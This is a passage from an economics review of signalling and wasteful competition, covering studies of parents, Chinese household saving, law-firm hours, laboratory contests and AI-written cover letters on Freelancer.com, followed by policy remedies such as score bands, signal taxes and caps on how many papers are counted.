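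Less educated parents also spent more time with their children, though the increase was smaller. This fits poorly with the second half of the prediction, that families with little chance of a good place would cut back. Perhaps something else raised childcare time in every family and hid the effect of discouragement. Or perhaps parents are more like the contestants in Hopkins and Kornienko's work on status, where almost everyone tries harder when rivals get stronger.

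### Saving for a son's marriage

In Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's model, parents save too much so that their sons can marry well. There is evidence of similar behaviour in China, where men of marrying age increasingly outnumber women, so some will not find a wife. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, argue that parents of sons responded by saving more, to make their sons more attractive as husbands. Comparing regions and households, they estimate that this could account for about half of the rise in China's household savings rate between 1990 and 2007.

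Wei and Zhang (2016) report in a review that the savings of families with unmarried daughters appear unrelated to the local balance of the sexes. If people saved more in regions with many young men for a reason unrelated to competition for wives, such as poor pensions, families with daughters should save more there too. Wei and Zhang also report that families with sons in the more unbalanced regions are more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs to earn more. This matches the result in Bhaskar and Hopkins's marriage model that the more numerous side invests more.

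The figure of one half is less secure than the difference between families with sons and families with daughters, because it uses differences between regions and households to estimate the effect of a national change. Part of the effect is also indirect. Families competing for wives bid up house prices, and Wei and Zhang find that this leads other households to save more too. They attribute nearly half of the rise in Chinese house prices to the shortage of women. Wei's later NBER summary, *The Competitive Saving Motive in China*, lists Singapore, India, Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan as other places with unbalanced numbers of young men and women, where economists could look for the same pattern.

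Wealth is visible, as in the savings model, so the Chinese evidence shows competition raising investment rather than signals of a hidden quality. It is weak evidence about discouragement, because average savings could rise even if the poorest families with sons decided they had no chance and stopped trying.

### The rat race

In a 1976 paper, George Akerlof described how workers can end up working too hard even when their work is useful. Suppose workers on an assembly line share its output equally, lines run at different speeds, and anyone can join any line because nobody can tell how able each worker is. The figures below are invented.

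| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able worker's output | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Less able worker's burden | 1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Able worker's output | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Able worker's burden | 1.6 | 2 | 3.3 |

If ability were visible, the able workers would run their own line at speed 2 and keep 2 each after subtracting the burden of the work. The less able would work at speed 1 and keep 1. But when ability is hidden, a less able worker who joins the line at speed 2 gets a share of nearly 4 and keeps about 1.4. Others follow her until average output on that line falls to 3.6, when joining no longer makes them better off. The able workers then keep only 1.6 each.

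The able workers can do better by moving to speed 3, where they produce 5 and keep 1.7. Less able workers will not follow them, because each would bear a burden of 5.5 for a share of at most 5. The able workers therefore work faster than they would like. The last increase in speed adds 1 to each able worker's output and 1.3 to her burden, so the loss is 0.3. If the extra effort were useless, as education is in Spence's example, the loss would be the whole 1.3.

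#### Billable hours

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for a rat race in large American law firms. These firms hire young lawyers as associates and later promote some to partner. Partners share the firm's income, so each has a weak incentive to work. If ten partners share equally, one who brings in an extra 1,000 dollars keeps 100. Partners would therefore like colleagues who are naturally inclined to work hard. They cannot observe an associate's inclinations, but they can count her billable hours, the hours the firm charges to clients. Associates who want to be partners work long hours to show that they have this inclination, whether or not they do.

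Rosenthal and Strange (2006), in *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, call a study of two law firms by Landers and colleagues the best test of the rat race to date. They report that both associates and partners thought hours were crucial in deciding who became a partner. Lawyers worked long hours, especially the young ones, and would have liked to work less even if their income fell.

The wish for shorter hours is the important finding, because it suggests that associates don't work long hours just because they enjoy the work or want the money. Any one of them could cut her hours, but she would then look less committed than the rest. A larger but less careful poll by the *ABA Journal*, described in Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007), found the same wish. Of its 2,377 respondents, mostly young lawyers, 84.2 per cent would have accepted less pay for lower billable-hour requirements.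 The lawyers chose whether to take part, so the poll may have attracted the unhappy ones.

Still, people can be unhappy with their hours without being in a rat race. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024), in *Work Hours Mismatch*, used administrative records from Washington State to show that workers have little say over their hours at a given employer. Unlike overworked lawyers, these workers commonly wanted longer hours than their employers offered. But if employers often set hours that don't suit their staff, that may also be why some lawyers are overworked.

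The link between long hours and promotion has another explanation. Gicheva (2013), in *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, followed people who registered for the American business-school admission test and a national sample of people who were young in 1979. Among those working more than 47 hours a week, an extra five hours went with wage growth about 1 per cent a year faster. Below that level, hours had no measurable link to wage growth.

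Her model accounts for this without hidden information, since employers know everything about workers from the start. People learn by working, and the skills they gain are worth more in senior jobs. Those who learn quickly or mind long hours less therefore choose careers that lead to promotion and work long hours early on to build those skills. A lawyer in this model would also work long hours and become a partner, but the hours would suit her. The two accounts therefore differ on whether lawyers want shorter hours, and for law firms Landers and colleagues' evidence that they do comes from opinions at only two firms.

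#### More rivals, longer hours

Landers and colleagues tested whether long hours work as a signal, and Rosenthal and Strange tested whether more competition makes those hours longer. Rosenthal and Strange used the 1990 American census to compare places with many and few rivals. Male lawyers and judges in their thirties worked an average of 50.3 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 48.3 in the smaller cities of Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento. Hours differed little between the two groups of cities for those in their forties, who had mostly made their reputations already.

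Comparing hours across cities is not enough to show that competition makes people work longer, because hard workers might move to big cities and work there may pay better. Rosenthal and Strange therefore counted each professional's rivals, meaning people of similar age, and in one version similar pay, who worked nearby. They also measured how much each professional would gain by getting ahead. Where the gain was small, professionals with more rivals worked shorter hours. As the gain grew, those with more rivals worked longer hours. This link was much stronger for young professionals than for middle-aged ones or for workers in other occupations, and it held after controlling for differences between more than 6,000 combinations of occupation and city. A general liking for work would not easily produce that pattern, although ambitious people may still seek out places with many rivals and large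 rewards.

Rosenthal and Strange estimate that in the largest cities rivals add at least one standard working week a year to a young professional's hours. They call that large, though it comes to less than an hour a week. Their sample includes only people who work at least 35 hours a week, so it would leave out a young lawyer who responded to stronger rivals by going part-time. Like the other studies, theirs can detect people who try harder but may miss those who give up.

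### Contests in the laboratory

Experiments can rule out some rival explanations because the experimenter decides how people compete and what they can win. For the field experiment in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) hired people for a task with a minimum working time. Most worked past the minimum even with no financial reason to do so. Offering a prize to the best performers raised working time and effort by more than 80 per cent. But effort was similar under a piece rate, so people may have worked longer because they could earn more, with the competition itself adding little. This fits Lazear and Rosen's theory, in which a tournament and a piece rate can produce the same effort.

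In *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, Müller and Schotter (2010) tested Moldovanu and Sela's theory of how to divide prize money in a contest, using laboratory subjects of different ability. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. Average behaviour was consistent with the theory, but individual behaviour was not. Low-ability subjects dropped out, making little or no effort, and high-ability subjects tried too hard.

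This did not show in the averages because the two errors offset each other. Suppose the theory predicts an effort of 4 for a weak subject and 6 for a strong one. If the weak subject does nothing and the strong one makes an effort of 10, the average is still 5. The same could happen with parents' time or family savings, so a study whose averages match the theory may have missed a good deal of discouragement among weaker competitors.

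Some dropping out is consistent with the theory. In the earlier example of ten applicants for one job, an applicant of middling ability sends a signal of only 0.04 and loses almost nothing by sending none. Müller and Schotter's subjects went further and gave up where some effort would have been worthwhile. The strong subjects' excess effort is harder to interpret, because people in a laboratory may enjoy winning for its own sake and are not competing for a career. If job applicants behave the same way, the winners will spend more of the job's value than the waste ratio implies, and weaker applicants will spend less.

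The experiment supports the split between strong and weak contestants more directly than any of the studies of real markets, but it does not test the effect of scarcity. Müller and Schotter compared people of different ability within a contest, whereas Hopkins predicts that a person of given ability will change her effort when the market gets tougher. Weak subjects who give up too early in an ordinary contest would probably give up in a tougher one as well, but since some would already have stopped trying, a further loss of jobs might discourage fewer people than the model predicts.

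## Cover letters after language models

The studies so far show what people do when their rivals or prizes change. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, instead changed how much effort it takes to compete. It runs on a large language model, software that can write a letter about any job in seconds, so an applicant who has barely looked at an advertisement can now sound as if she has read it closely.

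Spence and Hopkins wrote about education, but their signalling models, applied to cover letters, suggest that the effect of language models depends on which applicants can now write letters with less effort.

Suppose a language model lets everyone write a letter of the same quality in a quarter of the time. As with an easier test, applicants would spend as much time as before and write better letters. In the first worked example with fixed pay, each would send a signal twice as strong. Employers would still learn who is able.

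That result needs letters that can always get better. Suppose instead that no letter can be better than 1, which is what the ablest applicant used to send. After the same cut in costs, everyone with ability above 0.25 sends the perfect letter, and employers cannot tell three quarters of the applicants apart. (At 0.25 an applicant is indifferent. Her usual letter leaves her 0.125, and the perfect letter brings an average job worth 0.625 at a cost of 0.5.)

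A language model might also help weak writers more than strong ones, which lowers the cost advantage σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1 in the worked example, the waste ratio rises from 50 to 91 per cent, because applicants who find writing almost equally easy have to work very hard to stand out. If σ falls to zero, a weaker applicant can copy an abler one's letter with the same effort. If good letters also take no effort, everybody sends one, and the letters no longer waste effort or provide information about applicants.

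### What a tailored letter was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, an online market where employers post short tasks and workers worldwide apply with a letter and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars, and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

They had a language model score how closely each letter fitted the job, from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal, and four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions count double, but score zero if the letter is nearly identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two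 human readers' scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, a letter score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by 25.67 dollars, when the average price was 149 dollars. Employers presumably valued tailored letters because they showed care. Workers took an average of a minute and a half between opening an advertisement and applying, and when the same worker took longer, her letter scored higher. Hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. But once Galdin and Silbert accounted for how long each worker had spent and how fast she wrote, the score no longer helped to predict the rating. Employers could not see how long a worker had spent, so they used the letter to judge it.

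The table compares that period with the months after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation of letter score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation of reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish per point of letter score | 1.7 points | none |

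In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a cover letter in one click, and employers cannot see who uses it. Letters from the tool scored 11.9 on average. Among these letters, the ones that took longer scored lower, whereas letters that took longer used to score higher. Time spent on a letter still predicted a good result on the job, but employers could no longer judge that time from the letter.

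Letter scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6, up from 3.0. If everyone had reached a ceiling, the letters would have become alike. However, a high score could now come from either two minutes of attention or one click. This fits better with some applicants losing an advantage in the effort a good letter took than with an equal cut in everyone's effort.

But the average job also attracted more applications after ChatGPT, 63 compared with 29 before, and busier employers might have paid less attention to letters anyway. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by counting only the applications that an employer had probably looked at, which is how they arrived at the $14.85 figure.

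### Who gained from the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the new tool, which allows a better comparison.

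Access to the tool increased the tailoring of workers' letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it increased tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were poorly tailored gained the most. For a worker whose earlier tailoring was one standard deviation above average, access had only about half the usual effect. The tool therefore narrowed the gap between good and bad writers, as in the case of a falling σ.

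Better letters did little to help the workers who sent them. Access raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5 per cent, but Cui and colleagues regard this estimate as fragile because it disappears if the two groups of workers were already following slightly different trends. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers put more weight on past work and reviews, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22 per cent stronger.

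The evidence for these market-wide changes is a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of access. Three details still make the tool a likely cause. The drop came within a month of the launch. It appeared at every level of tailoring, so employers had not simply stopped caring above a certain standard. It was also larger for employers who had hired before (51 per cent) than for newcomers (about 28 per cent), who had less idea what letters used to be worth.

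The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it, so people who wrote their own letters lost out too. An employer who cannot tell which letters were written with the tool has to discount them all.

Some workers edited the tool's drafts, but three quarters of the letters were sent within a minute. Those who had been better writers spent longer editing. When the same worker edited for about three more minutes, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44 per cent. But she may have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited her, so the editing itself may not have helped.

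Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, found a similar result outside the platform, in two field experiments on cover letters with job-seekers and recruiters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters brought no more interview invitations. The improvements were in the standard parts of the letter, which have little influence on recruiters. The models also removed grammatical errors but used longer words, which made the text harder to read. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good human-written letters.

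Applicants in those experiments had the free ChatGPT 3.5, according to *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a news item reposted by a Shanghai university. Later models write much better and may well improve the parts of a letter that recruiters read closely. It is doubtful that this would help applicants, because on Freelancer.com the tool improved the job-specific content and employers responded by trusting that content less.

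### Hiring without letters

None of this shows who would get the jobs if letters became worthless, because nobody can observe ability directly. Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a model based on Spence's. Each worker has a hidden ability, a, and a private cost, c, of doing the job. She chooses a price, b, and an amount of effort, e, to put into her letter. If P is her chance of getting the job, she expects

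P × (b − c) − e²/(2 exp(a))

The second term is the cost of effort, which is lower for more able workers. A letter's score depends on effort and partly on luck. Employers see the score, the price and facts such as the worker's reputation and country, and choose the best combination of expected ability and price.

Galdin and Silbert used data on how P changes with price and effort to work out each worker's cost and ability. Suppose a worker asks for 140 dollars and has a 3 per cent chance of the job, and each extra dollar in her price would lower that chance by 0.03 percentage points. Raising her price by a dollar then gains her 3 cents on average and loses her 0.03 per cent of b − c. If 140 dollars is her best price, the gain and loss are equal, so b − c is 100 dollars and the job costs her 40. Now suppose that another minute on the letter would raise her chance by half a percentage point,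 which is worth 50 cents. If she stops after 1.5 minutes, effort must be costing her 50 cents a minute by then, so exp(a) is 3. Another worker in the same position who stopped after half a minute would have an exp(a) of 1.

Ability here therefore means whatever makes a worker willing to put effort into a letter, so a brilliant programmer who hates writing counts as less able. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that this measure captures something employers want, but the results below depend on the measure.

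By this measure, employers would pay 52 dollars for one standard deviation of ability. Visible facts about a worker explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, so employers learn little about ability without the letter. More able workers also tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, which makes it harder for them to compete on price.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that take no effort to write and give employers no information, leaving everything else as it was before ChatGPT. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The changes also depend on how costly the job is to the worker.

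| Change in hiring | Fifth with the lowest costs | Fifth with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers with high costs lose most, because their letters had justified their prices. Average pay falls by 5 per cent. Workers as a group end up 4 per cent worse off, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers gain slightly, because lower pay more than makes up for weaker recruits. The total loss is only 1 per cent.

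In Hoppe and colleagues' model, where workers and firms split their output in fixed shares, workers might vote to abolish signalling and firms stood to lose from its abolition. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, workers set their own prices. Without cover letters they compete harder on price, so they bear much of the loss.

Cui and colleagues found no change in prices, pay, or the share of jobs filled in the five months after the tool arrived. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which removes all the information in letters, whereas the tool removed about half of it and employers could still use reviews. The simulated fall in the share of jobs filled is also small, from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent. First-time job-seekers have no reviews, so they may lose more than these freelancers did, and their employers may have less other information to judge them by.

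### When employers raise the bar

When cover letters are easy to write, an employer can ask for more, such as longer statements or take-home assignments. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) work out the best rule for an employer with a fixed number of places. The employer sees part of each applicant's quality, such as her qualifications and work history, and she submits a report on the rest, which could be a letter or an assignment. An honest report costs her nothing, while exaggerating costs less the more "manipulation ability" she has. Every applicant values a place at 1, no money changes hands, and the employer announces its rule in advance. The strongest assumption is that, among applicants who look the same on paper, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality.

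As an illustration, suppose hidden quality, x, is evenly spread between 0 and 1 among applicants who look the same on paper. A report of r costs ((r − x)/θ)², where θ is the knack. An applicant will meet the requirement r if this cost is at most 1, that is, if x + θ is at least r. The employer sets r so that half of the applicants pass.

| Range of the knack, θ | Required report | Average hidden quality of those who pass | Share of the place's value they spend |
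|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 to 101 | 101 | 0.67 | 99% |
| 1 to 101 | 51.5 | 0.502 | 50% |

From the first row to the second, everyone's knack rises by 99. The employer raises the requirement and the same people pass, but they now spend nearly the whole value of the place. Applicants' knacks are now almost equal in proportion, so hidden quality saves an able applicant very little. Spending therefore rises here, whereas it stayed the same when everyone's costs were divided by four.

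In the third row, the knack for exaggeration varies widely from person to person, and passing shows almost nothing else. Hidden quality among those who pass is barely above the average of 0.5. Qian and Yu prove that as the knack becomes more spread out among similar-looking applicants, the gain from reading reports shrinks to nothing under any rule. The best policy for employer and applicants together then approaches hiring on visible quality alone. When the spread is limited, a small gain remains, and a rule with two routes captures nearly all of it. The employer admits applicants with strong records without a report, and lets some of those it would otherwise reject try to qualify by submitting one.

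An employer that cares only about whom it hires may choose a rule that is much worse for applicants. Qian and Yu construct a case in which visible quality already identifies the right people, and the knack that applicants share improves faster than the differences between them grow. The employer demands a report from everyone it means to hire and sets the requirement so high that meeting it costs almost as much as the job is worth, yet they all comply. With quadratic costs, a common knack of 1,000 and individual differences of around 20, a typical successful applicant bears a cost of about 96 per cent of the job's value. The employer still hires exactly the people it wanted, so this rule is as good for it as any other.

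Their theorem shows that such a rule can be optimal for an employer, but not that employers are likely to choose it. In this example, an employer that required no report would hire the same people without having to read reports. The evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that employers rely less on letters, though employers on freelance platforms do not set long assignments.

Evidence is mixed on Qian and Yu's assumption that the knack is unrelated to hidden quality. Cui and colleagues found that, among workers with access to the tool, those who used it had previously written equally tailored letters and won jobs at a similar rate to those who did not, so using it revealed little about ability. But the tool helped weaker writers most, and Qian and Yu acknowledge that the knack may then be related to hidden quality, which their theorems do not cover.

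## Rules that reduce the cost of competing

An employer that keeps raising its requirements can lead applicants to spend almost as much on getting a job as the job is worth. Making tests harder or easier would not change the share of the job's value they spend, and caps on applications mainly relieve congestion. Other rules hide part of the ranking, tax signals, sell places or count fewer achievements. Most of these help some applicants and harm others, and several leave employers knowing less about applicants.

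### Publishing coarser scores

In the first worked example with fixed pay, where a signal of x costs x²/(2z), hiding the signals and assigning jobs by lottery would give every worker a job worth 0.5 on average, leaving all but the ablest better off. Employers would lose because the best workers would no longer go to the best jobs. If a match produces ability times job quality, average output would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. Workers would gain 0.25 on average and output would fall by about 0.08, so the lottery is worth having unless a unit of output matters more than three times as much as a unit of workers' payoff.

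Able workers lose more from a lottery when signalling is much easier for them. If signal x costs a worker of ability z an amount x²/(2z³), she spends a quarter of her job's value on competing and keeps 3z/4. The lottery still gives her an expected 0.5, so it leaves everyone with ability above 2/3 worse off than competing would.

*Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025) shows when a coarser ranking can help everybody. In its model, a large number of students who all rank the colleges alike take a test, and the best performers get the best college places. Instead of publishing exact ranks, the authority groups some students into a band and allocates the band's places among them by lottery.

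Their Proposition 1 shows that a single band helps everyone if and only if it helps the most able student in it. She gives up the best place in the band for an average one, but she no longer has to stay ahead of the others. She gains if many of them are nearly as able as she is, because staying ahead took a lot of effort, and loses if most are far less able, because it took little.

The table gives workers' payoffs under different bands in an invented job market. Jobs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and signals again cost x²/(2z), but a tenth of the workers have ability below 0.2, half are between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rest are between 0.4 and 1. Ability is evenly spread within each group.

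| Worker's ability | No band | Bottom 60% in a band | Bottom 76% in a band | Everyone in a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

A band for the bottom 60 per cent helps even the ablest workers, who are outside it. Workers in the band send no signal and expect a job worth 0.30, so they would give up less to move higher. The signal needed to deter them from competing for better jobs falls from 0.57 to 0.49, and everyone above the band can signal a little less. Widening the band eventually removes this gain. At 76 per cent, workers outside the band are as well off as they would be without one, and if the band includes everyone, the ablest are worse off than with no band.

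Krishna and colleagues also prove that no set of bands can help everyone if there are steadily fewer students at higher levels of ability. Ability here means the term that divides the cost of the signal. If a signal costs x²/(2z³), ability is z³, which is close to zero for most workers, so any band would hurt somebody. Grouping the places in more complicated ways does not avoid this problem and can also look unfair. For example, if colleges of quality 1 and 4 shared one lottery and colleges of quality 3 and 6 shared another, some students in the top half would end up at a worse college than some in the bottom half.

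#### The Turkish entrance exam

To see how large a band might be in practice, Krishna and colleagues used data on Turkish students, who take a national university entrance exam at the end of high school and can retake it every year. They inferred the value of a better place from students' decisions to retake the exam. Even students with nearly perfect scores retake it, which implies that the value of a place rises sharply at the very top. The researchers inferred the cost of a higher score from students' choices of selective schools, private schools and preparatory courses. From the value and the cost, they worked out how ability is distributed, then simulated the contest with and without bands.

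A band for the bottom 52 per cent of students would leave nobody worse off, however much more valuable one college is than another. If the estimated college values are also used, the band could cover about 63 per cent of students. Average utility would then rise by 32 per cent overall and by 83 per cent for students inside the band, while students above it would be unaffected.

The simulated students in the band stop preparing for the exam. Krishna and colleagues assume that preparation has a net cost, as in Spence's model, which is reasonable for drilling in exam technique. But their measure of effort includes going to a selective or private school, where students presumably learn other things too. Their welfare figures also cover only the students, and leave out the colleges in the bottom 63 per cent, which would get a random mix of students, and the employers who later hire from them.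 Not every student would end up happier, because the gain is what she expects before the lottery. A student near the top of the band could draw one of the worst places.

Real exam scores also involve luck, which the simple model leaves out. When Krishna and colleagues simulated the same band in a fuller model with luck and retakes, everyone still gained on average.

Krishna and colleagues then tested the scheme on 602 people in a laboratory. Each had an ability level and could buy "virtual study materials" to reach the threshold of the college they wanted. The band raised total welfare by 18.9 per cent, close to the predicted 20 per cent. Low-ability subjects gained over 70 per cent. High-ability subjects should have been unaffected but lost 1.7 per cent, because some of those just above the band bought nothing and took the lottery instead. The researchers suggest that some people like to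 leave a choice to chance. The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance, so subjects did not compete with each other. The experiment therefore shows that people understand the incentives a band gives them, but not that a real contest would reach the outcome the theory predicts.

### Taxing signals

The economist Robert Frank has long argued that people spend too much on getting ahead of one another and that a progressive tax on consumption would restrain them. A tax on signals follows the same reasoning. The government can return the revenue from such a tax, whereas nobody can recover the hours spent on a harder test.

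Suppose that, in the first worked example, the government charges a tax of x²/2 on a signal of x and shares the revenue equally among the workers. More able workers still send higher signals, so everyone gets the same job as before.

| Worker's ability | Cost of effort, no tax | Cost of effort, tax | Payoff, no tax | Payoff, tax and refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
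| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average cost of effort falls from 0.25 to 0.18, and nobody is worse off. Output stays at 1/3, whereas the lottery lowered it to 1/4. But the most able worker ends up as well off as before only because ability is evenly spread and σ is 1. If the cost of effort were x²/(2z³), the same tax and refund would leave her with 0.71 instead of 0.75.

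A tax ten times as high would cut the average cost of effort to 0.06. Workers would then pay mostly in tax, and a euro of tax is the same burden for able and weaker workers. Weaker workers would have very little reason not to buy a higher signal, so a small mistake about what others will do could upset the ranking.

Hopkins's results on fixed pay are a reason for caution about taxing a signal that is also a useful skill. If workers receive a fixed share of what they produce, the least able already get too little education, and a tax on all education would leave them with even less. In the earlier example, workers below ability 0.375 get too little in the easy market. A tax only on education above 0.19 units, the amount a worker of that ability gets, would not affect them, because signals are determined from the bottom up. In the tough market, everyone below 0.5 gets too little, so the tax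 would have to start at 0.25 units. The government would therefore need to know how the market had changed. The case for a tax is simpler with flexible pay, because everyone above the lowest ability gets too much education.

### Selling places

Selling the places goes further than a tax. A price can sort people when abler people gain more from a better place, but not in the first worked example, where everyone values a given job equally. Suppose the two workers and two firms in the earlier example, with abilities and qualities of 1 and 2, are instead students and schools, and each student earns what her match produces. At any price between 1 and 2, the abler student buys the place at the better school, because it adds 2 to her earnings and would add only 1 to her rival's. Total earnings are 5, and the price only moves money from one person to another.

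But if the abler student has less than 1 to spend and cannot borrow, her rival outbids her and total earnings are 4. An exam would avoid this. Suppose a score of x takes effort worth x divided by ability. A score of 1 then keeps the weaker student out and takes the abler one effort worth 0.5, which leaves 4.5. If the abler student is too poor to pay in more than half of cases, the exam does better on average than the price. If the exam took her effort worth only 0.25, it would do better if she was too poor in more than a quarter of cases.

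Raquel Fernández and Jordi Galí compared contests with prices in markets where some people cannot borrow. *Education and Borrowing Constraints*, a working paper on the same question, finds that exams always match students to schools better than markets do. Total consumption is higher under exams only if the exam is powerful enough, which in the paper's example means a low cost for the abler student. If the government can observe wealth, the best scheme is for schools to charge market prices and the government to give fellowships to needy students who reach a certain exam score. Richer students then have no reason to spend effort on the exam.

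When pay is flexible, applicants can compete for a better job by accepting lower wages. An unpaid internship is an extreme case, and people without savings can rarely afford one. Fixed pay scales prevent this kind of competition, which protects poorer applicants but leaves them to compete through signals.

### Schools that sell the signal

So far the test or degree has been fixed, and somebody else decides what to do with the results. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies schools that choose how much their credentials reveal. Each school sets a fee and a rule that turns students' effort into a grade or certificate. Employers see only the school and the certificate, and they don't hire anyone who hasn't attended a school.

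Spence's two groups of workers can illustrate the result. Half the students are less able and produce 1, and the other half are able and produce 2. A unit of effort costs the less able 1 and the able ½. A school with no competitors gives everyone the same certificate, so employers pay everyone the average, 1.5, and the school charges a fee of 1.5. When several schools compete, each tries to attract able students, who want to stand out. Fees fall to zero, and the schools offer certificates that show how hard a student has worked.

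| | One school | Competing schools |
|---|---|---|
| Able student keeps | 0 | 1.5 |
| Less able student keeps | 0 | 1 |
| School's income per student | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average cost of wasted effort | 0 | 0.25 |

Able students then do one unit of effort, just enough to deter the others. Camboni and colleagues find many possible outcomes when schools compete, but regard this one as the most robust. Students are much better off with competition, though it wastes a sixth of what they produce.

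The single school sometimes reveals which students are able. For example, if less able workers would lose an employer money even when they worked for nothing, the school charges almost 2 and asks for a token amount of effort, so that only able students enrol. Employers then hire the right people, and hardly any effort is wasted. Competing schools would charge nothing, and able students would need two units of effort to keep the others out, a burden equivalent to half of what they produce.

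Camboni and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a million different credentials are on offer in the United States. If their model is right, new providers of badges and short certificates will make credentials cheaper but may not reduce the effort people put into standing out. The case for a single school is weaker when students cannot borrow. The school may then have to lower its fee so far to fill its places that unsuitable students also enrol, and employers can't tell them from the suitable ones. Competition between schools can then increase total output because the right people get hired. A cap on fees can have the same effect.

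Schools could also agree among themselves to reveal less. Camboni and colleagues cite the policies of several business schools against disclosing grades to employers as an example of an uninformative credential. Each school would be tempted to break such an agreement to attract the best students.

### Counting fewer papers

Academic hiring committees can decide on their own to limit the number of papers they consider. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might help. Researchers publish so much that their colleagues may be unable to read all of it properly, and some count papers instead. The guidance suggests that counting may have encouraged predatory journals, groups of reviewers who collude, and papers with very small results.

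AI has made papers easier to produce. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports and broadly supports a hiring rule that a group of theoretical computer scientists proposed in 2026. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test her understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for instance by asking her to explain them at a blackboard.

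According to Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, the UK's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch funding agencies already look at only a few publications. Huiberts argues that a researcher under such a rule has no reason to write a paper unless it will be better than her third best, so she works slowly and carefully.

That is mostly right, but extra papers still give her more chances at a good one. Suppose each paper's quality is a random score between 0 and 1, and the committee adds up the scores of the three best.

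| Papers written | Expected total quality of all papers | Expected total quality of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 2.54 |
| 24 | 12.0 | 2.76 |

A thirteenth paper adds 0.5 to the total if the committee counts every paper, but only 0.03 if it counts the best three. The limit removes most of the reward for quantity, but if AI lets someone write 24 papers in the time that three used to take, she is still well ahead. In practice, a paper's quality also depends on the time she spends on it, so the case for writing fewer papers is stronger than in this example.

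The proposed rule helps committees, which have less to read, and candidates with a few excellent papers. It hurts candidates whose strength is a long run of useful smaller results, because three papers cannot show it. It also favours people who published a lot before July 2026, because the limit does not apply to their earlier work. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so three coauthored papers may show little about what the candidate contributed, a problem the test of understanding is meant to address.

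STOC, a leading conference in the field, has adopted a similar pair of rules for 2027. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), each author may appear on at most five submissions, and each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The limit might hurt students whose advisers are active, since an adviser with more than five papers has to leave somebody's out. The video might hurt authors who aren't native English speakers, if it influences reviewers.

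### Whether competition moves elsewhere

None of these rules makes good jobs less scarce, so an applicant who can no longer get ahead with one signal may turn to another.

In the first worked example, where σ is 1, applicants waste half of their gain. If a rule bans that signal and they turn to one with a σ of 0.5, the waste rises to two thirds, but if they turn to one with a σ of 3, it falls to a quarter. So a rule can help even if competition moves, provided that it moves to something that able people find much easier than others do, or that is useful in itself. Limiting applicants to three papers probably meets this test better than counting papers, because fewer people can write an excellent paper than can write a lot of papers.

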